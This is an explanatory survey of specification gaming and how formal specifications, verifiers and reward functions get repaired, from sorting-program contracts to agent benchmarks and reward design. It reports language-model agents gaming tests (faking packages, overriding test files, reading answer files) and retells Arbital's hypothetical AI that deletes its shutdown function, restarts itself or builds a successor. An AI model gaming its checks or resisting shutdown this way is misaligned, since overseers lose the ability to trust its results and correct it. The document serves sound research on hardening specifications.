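# Refining formal specifications after they have been gamed

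## Specifications, gaps and refinements

A formal specification is a condition that accepts or rejects behaviour, or scores it, and is precise enough for a machine or a person to apply literally. Engineers write specifications to tell a program, a robot or a language model what counts as success. Sometimes a system meets the condition in a way its author didn't want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The term "reward hacking" covers many of the same cases, though *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reserves it for exploits that target the reward or the measuring mechanism.

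When a system games its specification, people usually change the specification and run the system again. Quite often the system then finds another way to game it. Programmers, machine-learning researchers and legislators have each repaired a single specification several times. This raises two practical questions: why some repairs work while others only shift the problem elsewhere, and how far many past repairs are a reason to trust a specification.

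Specifications come in several forms:

- A reward function gives a number to what a learning system does, and training adjusts the system to collect more of it.
- A temporal-logic formula states what must hold over time, for instance that a robot always stays clear of the walls and eventually reaches the door.
- A theorem statement, written for software that checks every step of a proof, fixes what the proof has to establish.
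- A program contract states what a piece of code may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output.
- A test program, or verifier, checks a submitted result and assigns the reward or score.
- A regulation states which conduct the law permits, and officials and courts apply it.

### The gap as a set

Write S for the set of behaviours that the specification accepts, and I for the intent, the set of behaviours that the author would accept on full reflection. (If the specification gives scores, let S be everything that scores high enough to count as success.) Ideally S and I are the same set. They can come apart in two directions:

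- S \ I, everything in S that is not in I. This is the gap: behaviour that passes and shouldn't.
- I \ S, everything in I that is not in S. This is good behaviour that the specification turns away.

A gaming incident is an observed behaviour from the gap. It usually belongs to a larger exploit class, the set of behaviours that succeed through the same weakness. A refinement, or repair, replaces S with a new set S′ in response to an incident. The refinement is a patch if S′ excludes little more than the observed behaviour. Displacement occurs when a refinement blocks one exploit and the system switches to another that is still in the gap. The same refinement can also cause over-tightening, the opposite mistake, in which it rejects behaviour the author wanted and so enlarges I \ S.

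In software research, Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementations (I \ S is empty) and complete if it rejects all incorrect ones (S \ I is empty).

I is the harder of the pair to work with because nobody has a full list of it and, as Lahiri points out, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. Even a short request can leave I unclear. He gives the example of asking for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], one user wants [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of the 2, while another wants [1,3,4], which removes the 2 entirely because it had a duplicate. Until someone asks the user, either output could be correct or could belong to the gap.

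### A sorting program, specified five times

Sorting a list of integers is a good example of how a specification can be improved, because everyone agrees about I. Pucella (2009) uses it in *Logic and Computation Lecture 24* to teach students how specifications go wrong. He starts by requiring that the program take a list of integers and return a list of integers. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies this, so he adds that the output must be in increasing order. A program that returns a list containing only the first element of its input satisfies both requirements, since a one-element list is always in order.

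Returning an empty list is simpler still. An empty list contains no two elements in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted, and a program that always returns one passes every test of order. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report such a case in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by simulated evolution and gives more offspring to candidates that pass more tests, on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg's "repair" made the program return an empty list whatever the input.

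Suppose the author now repairs the specification one incident at a time. The input is [3,1,2] and the right answer is [1,2,3].

The obvious fix is to require that the output have the same length as the input. That rules out the empty list but still allows [0,0,0]. Also requiring every element of the output to occur in the input rules out the zeros, but for the input [3,1,2] the specification still accepts [1,1,1], which is in order, has three elements and uses only a number from the input. If every element of the input must also occur in the output, only the correct answer passes for [3,1,2], because three places have to hold three different numbers. But for [2,1,1], the specification still accepts [1,2,2] as well as the correct answer, [1,1,2].

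Each of these three additions excluded the latest bad output by requiring a property it happened to lack. None of them required every value to occur as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input (a permutation) does exactly that, so no further additions are needed.

| Requirement added | Wrong output that still passes | Outputs accepted for [3,1,2] | Outputs accepted for [2,1,1] |
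|---|---|---|---|
| Output is in order | [] for [3,1,2] | unlimited | unlimited |
| Same length as input | [0,0,0] for [3,1,2] | unlimited | unlimited |
| Every output element occurs in the input | [1,1,1] for [3,1,2] | 10 | 4 |
| Every input element occurs in the output | [1,2,2] for [2,1,1] | 1 | 2 |
| Output is a rearrangement of the input | none | 1 | 1 |

The proof that only one list can satisfy the final version is short, and *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) contains it. Take two lists that are both sorted rearrangements of the same input. Each must begin with the smallest element of the input, so their first elements are equal. Remove that element from both, and what remains is again two sorted rearrangements of one shorter list. Repeat until nothing is left. The lists agree at every place, so they are the same list. (The argument needs plain numbers. With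 records sorted by surname, two people called Smith could come in either order.)

The final requirement also makes the three earlier additions redundant, because a rearrangement of the input already has the right length and the right elements. The author can therefore delete those clauses. The finished specification is shorter than the version that still had a gap, and requires only that the output be in order and be a rearrangement of the input.

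The specification in the fourth row of the table accepts wrong outputs only when the list contains repeated numbers. An author who tested it only on lists without repeats would find that it accepted only the correct answer, and might reasonably stop there. For a list of n numbers with k distinct values, it accepts (n−1 choose k−1) different outputs, one for each way of sharing out the n places so that every value gets at least one. With ten numbers and five distinct values, it accepts 126 outputs, of which 125 are wrong.

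This matters for measuring a specification's quality automatically. Lahiri describes a method that alters the outputs in known pairs of input and correct output, then measures the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects. On inputs without repeats, the fourth version would get a perfect score. Lahiri is aware of the general difficulty and says the alterations need to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

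An author can just as easily over-tighten the specification here. After seeing [0,0,0], they might require each element to be strictly greater than the one before. That excludes [0,0,0] and would have excluded [1,1,1] and [1,2,2] in advance, but it also rejects the correct answer to [2,1,1] and to every other list with a repeated element. The stricter rule also still accepts [0,1,2] as an answer to [3,1,2].

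Even the final version is exact only about the output list, so a program that sorts correctly and also deletes the user's files satisfies it. The choice of what a specification covers determines where some of the gap will be. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the tests compared each program's output with target files, and one evolved program deleted those files. With nothing left to compare against, the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

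*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write programs with machine-checked proofs that the programs met their specifications. One specification was meant to require a sorted list without duplicates. Its central clause said that a value is in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. If the result is empty, both halves are false for every value, so the clause holds, and a model submitted the empty list with a valid proof. The clause allows the program to omit any of the input's values. For [5,3,5], it accepts [], [3] and [5] as well as the intended [3,5].

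Lahiri reports a similar slip in a specification for finding the elements that two arrays share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays but did not require the result to include every shared element, so the empty list passed. Changing "implies" to "exactly when" excluded the empty list.

### The refinement cycle

The sorting example omits most of the work of repairing a specification, because the right answer was always clear. In a real case, a careful repair has six steps.

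1. Decide whether the incident is gaming at all. A surprising solution can be a good one. Lehman and colleagues needed a whole category for cases in which evolution had simply done better than the experimenters expected. The doubt remains even when somebody has told the system to cheat. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, instructed language-model agents to pass tests without doing the tasks. A language model acting as judge classed 75% of the 4,848 passing runs as hacks, and the researchers discarded the runs it considered legitimate. Anyone who had "repaired" the tests against those would have been over-tightening from the start.

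2. Find the weakness behind the incident. One task in the same study asked the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing fake software packages, by starting a fake process, or by replacing the command that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Checking that the command is genuine leaves the fake packages and the fake process available. A broader diagnosis would be that the test relies on reports from a machine that the agent controls. The diagnosis matters because it determines how much of the gap the author even tries to remove.

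3. Change the specification. Rejecting the exact behaviour in the incident report is quickest, and yields a patch. Stating the property that the behaviour violated takes longer and sometimes means rewriting clauses that looked fine, as the rearrangement requirement did for sorting.

4. Check that honest solutions still pass. The measure is the legitimate solve rate, the share of honest attempts that the specification accepts. It is only as good as the variety of the attempts. When Zhong and colleagues checked repairs against a single reference solution for each task, a repair blocked a standard function for compiling custom code along with the real exploits, and the check missed it because the reference solution never used that function. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, ask for more: a review of whether the change alters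 what completing the task means, a replay of stored honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by a solver that has not seen the test code. If a repair fails any of these, the previous version stays in force and the repair goes back for revision.

5. Attack again. The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts at gaming that succeed, and a fall in it is evidence that the gap has shrunk, at least where the attacker looked. The best evidence comes from a held-out attacker, one that played no part in producing the repairs. Automated attack-and-repair loops run this step after every accepted change. When their attacker runs out of ideas, Zhong and colleagues declare the task "robust against the current hacker", which is a suitably modest thing to claim.

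6. Record what happened. A refinement history is the dated record of incidents, diagnoses, changes and test results for one specification. The diagnosis is the entry people are most tempted to leave out. "Now rejects [0,0,0]" tells a later reader very little. "Nothing tied the contents of the output to the input" would let that reader predict [1,1,1], since a rule about which numbers may appear ties the two together only loosely.

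After the record the cycle starts again, with the repaired specification as the new target.

### Programs that train and grade language models

Leaky specifications are an old problem, but a more pressing one now that developers train language models on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Similar programs score the benchmarks people use to compare models. A gap in a verifier can therefore train the model to exploit it and also inflate the score that would otherwise have exposed the problem.

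Such gaps are common. Zhong and colleagues audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a computer's command line, and found 323 (16%) that current models could game without seeing the test code. Zeng and colleagues found 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) in what they describe as a separate audit, but both papers report exactly 3,632 successful hacks, which suggests that the underlying runs overlap. The difference between the two percentages is not evidence of a rise over time. In both audits the researchers told the models to look for shortcuts, so the figures measure how many tasks have a reachable gap, not how often a model would look for one unprompted.

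Thaman measured how often 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, exploited shortcuts unprompted on tasks they could also have solved honestly. The rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The most telling comparison is between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one later trained mainly to imitate examples exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, and the one later trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so this is strong evidence of an association but somewhat weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

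A formal proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so it does not remove the problem. Bursuc and colleagues found that models could produce verified programs for 82% of their specifications in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions across three languages by hand, roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. That figure is imprecise because they checked only five solutions for each language and data source. Lahiri adds that developers increasingly accept AI-written code with little or no review, which makes a person less likely to notice that the sorted list was empty.

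Thaman found that simple repairs to the task environments, such as removing the agent's access to files meant for the grader, cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. But the models were only tested in the repaired environments, not trained in them, so they had not been rewarded for finding any exploits that remained.

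## Why closing one gap can open the next

A repair changes which behaviour a specification accepts, but the system still picks whatever scores best among the behaviour that remains. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, uses this to argue generally against fixing bad behaviour one case at a time. If a system ranks behaviour X highest and its programmers penalise X, the next-best behaviour is likely to be very similar to X, changed just enough to escape the penalty.

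Arbital's main example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a property of people's brain states. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. The programmers then give it more computing power, so it has more plans to choose from. For the sake of argument, the programmers see each plan before the AI carries it out and can still edit its goal.

- The AI plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin.
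- It plans to give them cocaine. The programmers go through the official schedule of prohibited drugs and penalise all of them.
- It considers inventing a new drug that isn't on the schedule. With some effort, the programmers define a category that covers forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone.
- It plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin and, after a penalty for that, to pay people to do it. The programmers extend the category to all involuntary drugging for pleasure, then trim it so that the AI won't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.
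- It plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. The programmers penalise persuading people to take drugs.

The AI then goes back to the rubbish, and all seems well. It keeps getting more capable until nobody can edit its goal against its will. At that point it discovers that it can alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

In Arbital's notation, the AI maximises a goal U_i in round i and reaches an optimum X_i that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty P_i, which changes the goal to U_{i+1}, and the AI then behaves acceptably. When the AI later gains more options, U_{i+1} has a new optimum X_{i+1}, which differs from X_i by about as much as is needed to avoid P_i. Every patch therefore works for a while, but the acceptable behaviour that follows shows only that the AI has no better exploit among its current options.

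Arbital lists three preconditions:

- The AI searches for behaviour that meets some criterion. Blocking X leaves the criterion in place, so a similar X′ that also meets it can still turn up.
- The domain is rich, meaning that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of X. Noughts and crosses isn't rich. If a program has a penalty for playing in the centre, its author can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works almost like the centre.
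- The programmers can't say exactly what they value in the domain. In chess they can, because the rules fix which final positions are wins. (A very weak chess program might still show the pattern. If it keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board and someone forbids that, it may well throw it onto the left edge.)

### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance* names the wider pattern. Calling a difficulty patch-resistant means predicting that most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and "just regenerate it somewhere else", though a more complex solution may still exist. Arbital traces most alleged cases to one of two causes.

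Staying switched on helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function and the AI deletes it. They penalise deletion, so the AI writes a function that restarts the AI after shutdown. They penalise running after shutdown, so the AI builds a second agent to continue its work while it is off.

The other cause is that human values are complicated. An AI built to increase smiling proposes pinning people's lips into a smile. If the programmers change the target to pleasure, it proposes heroin, and if they then exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetically modifying people to produce more of their own opiates. Arbital argues that the outcome that maximizes a simple target will almost never rank high on the complicated goal its author had in mind.

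Arbital's comparison with early AI research is more hopeful than the rest of the article. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express this kind of reasoning in logical rules had to keep adding special cases, until causal models captured the whole pattern compactly. Similarly, one requirement eventually replaced three clauses in the sorting specification.

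### A toy case with scores

Suppose the system chooses the highest-scoring behaviour that the specification accepts. Let h be the highest score among honest behaviours and g the highest score in the gap. A patch removes some behaviours from the gap, so the highest score left there is g′ ≤ g. If the patched specification still accepts the best honest behaviour, the system will behave honestly if g′ < h and cheat if g′ > h. If the two are equal, it could do either. A patch could remove 99% of the gap and still leave the system cheating, because the outcome depends on the highest score left in the gap, not on the gap's size.

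Suppose the best honest option scores 10 and the known exploits score 50, 48, 45 and 12. A stronger searcher can also find a previously unseen exploit that scores 30.

| Exploits blocked | Original system picks | Stronger searcher picks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 48 | 48 |
| 50, 48 | 45 | 45 |
| 50, 48, 45 | 12 | 30 |
| 50, 48, 45, 12 | 10 (honest) | 30 |

If each patch removes one exploit, the author needs four patches, and they don't stop the exploit worth 30. If all four exploits share a weakness, repairing it once is enough for the original system. That repair may also stop the exploit worth 30, but only if that exploit uses the same weakness.

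The two systems behave identically until the third patch is in place, because until then they can still use exploits that score higher than the one worth 30. A tester who ran the stronger searcher only once, at the start, and recorded the exploit it chose would not learn about the one worth 30.

Penalties also need care, because penalizing one exploit can move the system to another. Suppose one exploit is worth 50, another is worth 48, and honest behavior is worth 10. A penalty of 5 on the first exploit is enough to make the system switch to the second. If the first were the only exploit, the penalty would have to exceed 40 to make honest behavior the better choice.

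A specification can still have an exploitable gap after the system's behaviour stops changing. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) partly supports stopping repairs at that point. It proves that, under its assumptions, once a repair leaves the optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) unchanged, that policy does at least as well as a reference policy. But the theorem applies to the true optimum, which the system may not have found. In the table, the original system would stay honest indefinitely after the fourth patch, even though the exploit worth 30 would still be available.

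### How widely the system searches

A patch can be enough if the system never finds the exploits that remain. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and let them edit both. They trained eight models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the test passed. Only two learned to cheat, and the others got better at the puzzle. So a model may not exploit an open gap, even when training would reward it for doing so.

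Khalifa and colleagues next trained the models that hadn't cheated on about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2% contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then cheated in over 96% of its final evaluation, although one Llama model of similar size still almost never did. The Qwen model overrode the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without the examples changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Locking the test file would have blocked the larger model's usual exploit but not the smaller one's.

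In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games and had three models play the word game Wordle ten times in a row with full memory of earlier games. The models often needed several games to discover the file containing the answer, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. A one-game test would have missed much of this behavior.

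More capable agents search even more widely. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that more capable agents often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true one, and that behaviour sometimes changed suddenly at a certain level of capability. An outside observer would see this pattern in the case described by the last column of the table.

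In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume that an agent finds the exact maximum of a fixed objective that rewards outcomes. Under their conditions, making such an objective safe for a sufficiently capable agent requires an impractically large amount of information about what people want, and a patch adds very little of it. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Today's systems may not meet the theorem's conditions, and they acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking were benign and that changing the objective typically fixed them.

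The number of policies a system can choose from matters, as well as how skillfully it searches them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a substitute reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. If the system can choose any policy, including ones that pick actions at random, this is possible only when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives this result as a special case of a more general theorem. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. But unhackability is a stricter standard than a repair has to meet, since it requires that the two rewards never rank any two policies in opposite orders. A repair only has to ensure that the policy scoring highest on the substitute reward doesn't game the specification.

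### Whether exploits lie close together

The inequality g′ < h doesn't include distance, so if the next exploit scores above 10, the system will switch to it whether or not it resembles the old one. Arbital's further claim that the next exploit will be a near neighbour of the old one is plausible, because whatever made X score well will often do the same for things like X.

When exploits are close variants of one another, a narrow patch fails because another variant still works, but a single broader fix can block them all. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that when its verifier was used as a reward, an agent filled its answers with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. These overwhelmed the language model that did part of the judging, and it passed wrong answers. The variants were all similar, and adding one style check, the same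 for every task, prevented further reward hacking in follow-up experiments. By contrast, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated regulations, many patches addressed a loophole's wording and left its mechanism intact.

If exploits differ greatly from one another, even a narrow patch may remove a whole class of them. A patch that does so is enough on its own unless an unrelated exploit scores higher than honest work.

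### Whether honest work scores less

So far h has stayed at 10, but training can raise it. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether programs were correct. Answering "buggy" earned r points if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail. Answering "correct" earned b points without any check, even when it was a bluff. If the model finds a valid failing input in a fraction p of its attempts, honesty earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty should survive when pr is greater than b. Across several tasks, no run that met this condition ended with honesty collapsing.

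Honesty could also survive in runs that started slightly below the line, because practice raised p. On a logic task with the same structure, Bottman and Oblomkov set pr at 95% of b. In all four runs with a real checker, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four control runs, which paid honest answers at random with the same average payment at the start, so getting better at the task earned nothing extra.

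In the toy case, suppose the honest option yields 20 when it succeeds and succeeds half the time, which gives the average of 10. If practice raises the success rate to 70%, the average rises to 14, and the exploit worth 12 no longer needs a patch. The exploit worth 45 still does, because the honest option would average only 20 even if it always succeeded.

Raising the reward for honest answers helps only up to a point. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised pr to three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Making the task harder has the opposite effect on h. Roth and colleagues found that most of their models exploited the planted weaknesses more often as the games got harder.

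A large difference between genuine and gamed scores can also help the specification's author. In a cloud-scheduling task in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and gamed ones typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. A cap of 11 in the toy case would likewise remove all five exploits, including the one nobody has seen. It would also reject any genuine solution that scored above 11, and a system trained under the cap might learn to cheat while keeping its score below it.

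### Learning what the patches have in common

In a comment on Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with its basic view but doubted that anyone would build a system that maximises something subject to ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked "totally doomed". Adding a check to a verifier after an incident is close to this approach, but the style check in *Gaia2* worked. His objection is stronger for systems much more capable than the people who build them.

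Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed giving an AI all the patches as examples and having it learn what they are meant to prevent. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, but the robot keeps breaking vases of other colors. Armstrong would have the robot learn from these patches not to break vases at all. The robot needs to do some learning anyway, since even the rule about white vases has to cover every room and every kind of light.

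This works only if the intended rule is easier to learn than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so the vase example is a favourable one. In the sorting example, the bad outputs were [], [0,0,0], [1,1,1] and [1,2,2] (for the input [2,1,1]). A learner could conclude that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. It could also conclude that the output must be non-empty and contain no repeats, which fits all four patches but rejects the correct answer, [1,1,2]. More patches of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these rules, but one example of an acceptable output with a repeat would.

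The patches also have to be varied enough to cover dangers nobody has encountered yet. Arbital argues that a set of examples chosen by people is unlikely to specify every dimension that matters. Armstrong himself also worried that a system that learns from human corrections might learn to manipulate the human.

### Listing what is permitted

Arbital recommends permitting only certain kinds of plan, rather than allowing everything except a list of forbidden behaviours. In the toy case, permitting only the known honest options excludes the exploit worth 30 before anyone discovers it.

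The permitted set has to be somewhat wider than the examples, or the system could only repeat them. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives an example in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 are acceptable and 4, 14 and 28 are not. "Odd numbers" fits, but it also admits −1 and numbers of any size. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" admits nine numbers, "primes from 3 to 19" admits seven, and the original list admits four. The article proposes choosing a simple rule that admits as little as possible. An AI that learned to make burritos this way would stay close to the safe burritos it had seen, so nobody would have to think of every poison in advance.

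A permitted list can make the specification too strict. If there were an honest method worth 20 that nobody had thought of, the list would exclude it along with the exploits. Arbital suggests that the system could flag unusual steps for a person to approve. This recovers some of the excluded methods, but it takes up the person's time and depends on their judgement.

Familiar behaviour isn't always good, either. In Arbital's example, a cautious planner trying to produce smiles would administer existing drugs "like heroin" and refrain from inventing new ones. The boundary of the permitted set is also a specification, and Arbital warns that a powerful enough search may find something dangerous inside the set.

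Christiano (2016) questioned whether this kind of caution needs separate work. If the programmers have a method that would correctly identify burritos given enough time, a system able to learn what is "definitely a burrito" could already use that knowledge to earn its reward. He thought the situation was hopeless if the programmers have only examples and hope the system will extend them to new cases as intended.

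## Reward functions revised by hand and by learned corrections

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress, but it rode in circles. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe circling as a common loophole in which the agent collects reward for progress on every lap without reaching the goal.

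A rider can earn reward by circling whenever the reward function counts movement towards the goal and ignores movement away from it. Each place has a potential, Φ, a number that is higher the closer the place is to the goal. If a lap takes the rider through places with potentials 0, 3 and 5 and then back to 0, a reward for every increase gives 3 points, then 2, then none, for a total of 5 per lap. If reaching the goal earns 100 points, a rider with time for 21 laps scores more by circling than by going to the goal. A smaller reward for progress only raises the number of laps needed to exceed the reward for reaching the goal.

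Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) changed the form of the bonus instead. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. When γ is 1, the lap pays 3, then 2, then −5, which adds up to zero. Any other loop also pays zero, because each potential on the way round enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

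The same cancellation happens on routes that aren't loops. Over a route of T steps from s₀ to s_T, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route from the same starting point. The same term is left in a task that never ends, because γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Adding the same constant to the value of every policy can't change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues call this guarantee policy invariance, meaning that the same policies are optimal with or without the bonus. It holds for any choice of Φ, although a poor choice may slow learning.

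The condition about endings is easy to overlook. If a time limit stops the rider at the place with potential 5 and nobody has set that potential to zero, the rider keeps 5 points for being there, though it can collect them only once.

This repair rules out a whole class of exploits. The bonus cannot make a loop profitable, so nobody has to find such loops one by one. But the theorem does not cover flaws in the base reward. In the earlier toy case, an exploit scored 50 and honest behaviour scored 10. If both start from a state with potential 4, a potential-based bonus changes the scores to 46 and 6, and the system still chooses the exploit. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* mentions a racing agent that loops endlessly through checkpoints to collect points. If those points are the base reward, no potential-based bonus will make the agent finish the race.

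### Trial and error

Most designers don't rely on a theorem when they add rewards. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and judged that 13 clearly rewarded particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight. These rewards can make driving worse. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were among the ten papers they studied in detail, and none of those eight explicitly separated the extra rewards from the true reward or discussed policy invariance.

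All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions had used trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, and then changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with its driving. The sample is small and limited to driving, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is common elsewhere.

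Some of the resulting rewards have basic mistakes. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crashing car the higher score.

Such a reward is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre and loses 30 for a collision. If it crashes halfway through a 10 km trip, it ends with 50 − 30 = 20 points, while a parked car has none. Raising the penalty to 300 makes parking score higher than that trip. But driving still beats parking if the car averages more than 30 km between crashes, because 30 km of progress earns back the 300 points. A designer who wanted driving to beat parking only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes would need a penalty of 10 million.

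Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine reward functions. Every one of them would approve of a car that crashed more often than their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.)

Small penalties can be useful early in training. An agent that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, it may learn to stay parked. But if the designer lowers the penalty until the agent starts moving, the penalty is set for a bad driver and will be far too lenient once the agent improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it during training until it reaches its true value. This requires the designer to know the true value, which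 trial and error doesn't reveal.

More generally, a reward can overfit to the conditions in which the designer tested it, including the learning algorithm and the length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after settling on a reward, so the final agent searches harder than any agent used to check the reward. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward suits whichever algorithm the designer tested it with. In 2021, Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) took up the subject in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, whose subtitle names overfitting and invalid task specifications as the dangers.

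Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They think this may be due to trial and error, because a designer who sees a car going round in circles will change the reward. This helps, but the loopholes still in a published reward are likely to be ones that nobody noticed by watching. Some may be there because an earlier fix pushed the agent towards them, as the nearest unblocked strategy argument suggests.

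A suggested check, more careful than watching the agent drive, is to take a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour, change it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculate the return of both versions. If the bad version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole. The comparison at least lets the designer distinguish a faulty reward from poor learning, since both can look much the same in the agent's driving.

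They accept some trial and error. A designer may freely tune a separate shaping bonus, since it belongs to the learning method rather than the task definition. A designer may also watch an agent, realise that the task needs a better definition of success, and change the reward only to match the new definition. They object when a designer changes the definition of success because the agent isn't doing well at it.

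### Language models that revise rewards

Language models can now revise reward functions. In *iterative reward design*, a model reads a task description, writes several reward functions as short programs, receives feedback on the policies trained with each, and then writes new versions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs many such methods under the same conditions. In its main comparison, most methods had five rounds of eight candidate rewards, so each of their searches trained 40 policies. All 21 tasks were simulated robot control, and Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward.

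In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks for coding errors. The best produced a policy that pressed the button in 89% of attempts, and the worst produced one that never did. The method kept the best reward and gave the model a report on how each of that reward's components had changed during training. The model used this report to write the next version.

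Later rounds helped less and less. The benchmark paper says this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums and later revisions mainly adjust the coefficients. If so, the language model is doing what the driving researchers did by hand. Adjusting coefficients can't fix a reward that leaves out something important, because the reward has no coefficient for it.

They also measured how far each reward was from the *reference reward*, which was supplied with the task but never shown to the language model. Their distance measure ignores differences due to potential-based shaping. The distance is 0 for two rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, three of the four methods they measured produced rewards at a distance of about 0.2, so the language model understood the tasks fairly well from the start. Over five rounds of revision,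 the average distance rose slightly for every method. It fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten.

That result is consistent with the explanation about coefficients but does not prove it, since adjusting coefficients could also have moved the rewards closer to the reference reward. Moving away from the reference is not necessarily bad, because distance from it had almost no correlation with policy performance, and a reward can train a policy well without resembling the reference.

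Feedback between rounds of reward writing helped on tasks that were still unsolved and made little difference elsewhere. When one of the methods had a budget of 16 candidate rewards, results were about the same on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks whether the model wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst.

### A flaw in the score survives the revisions

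Most of the methods in the main comparison rank candidate rewards by a score that comes with the benchmark. If F is that score and A(R) is the policy that training produces under reward R, they search for the R that maximizes the expected value of F(A(R)).

This makes F a specification too, and the search optimises for it. If F gives bad behaviour a high score, a reward that teaches that behaviour counts as a good reward. Revising R against F can remove every difference between them without fixing this flaw in F. A better R can even help the policy exploit the flaw more fully.

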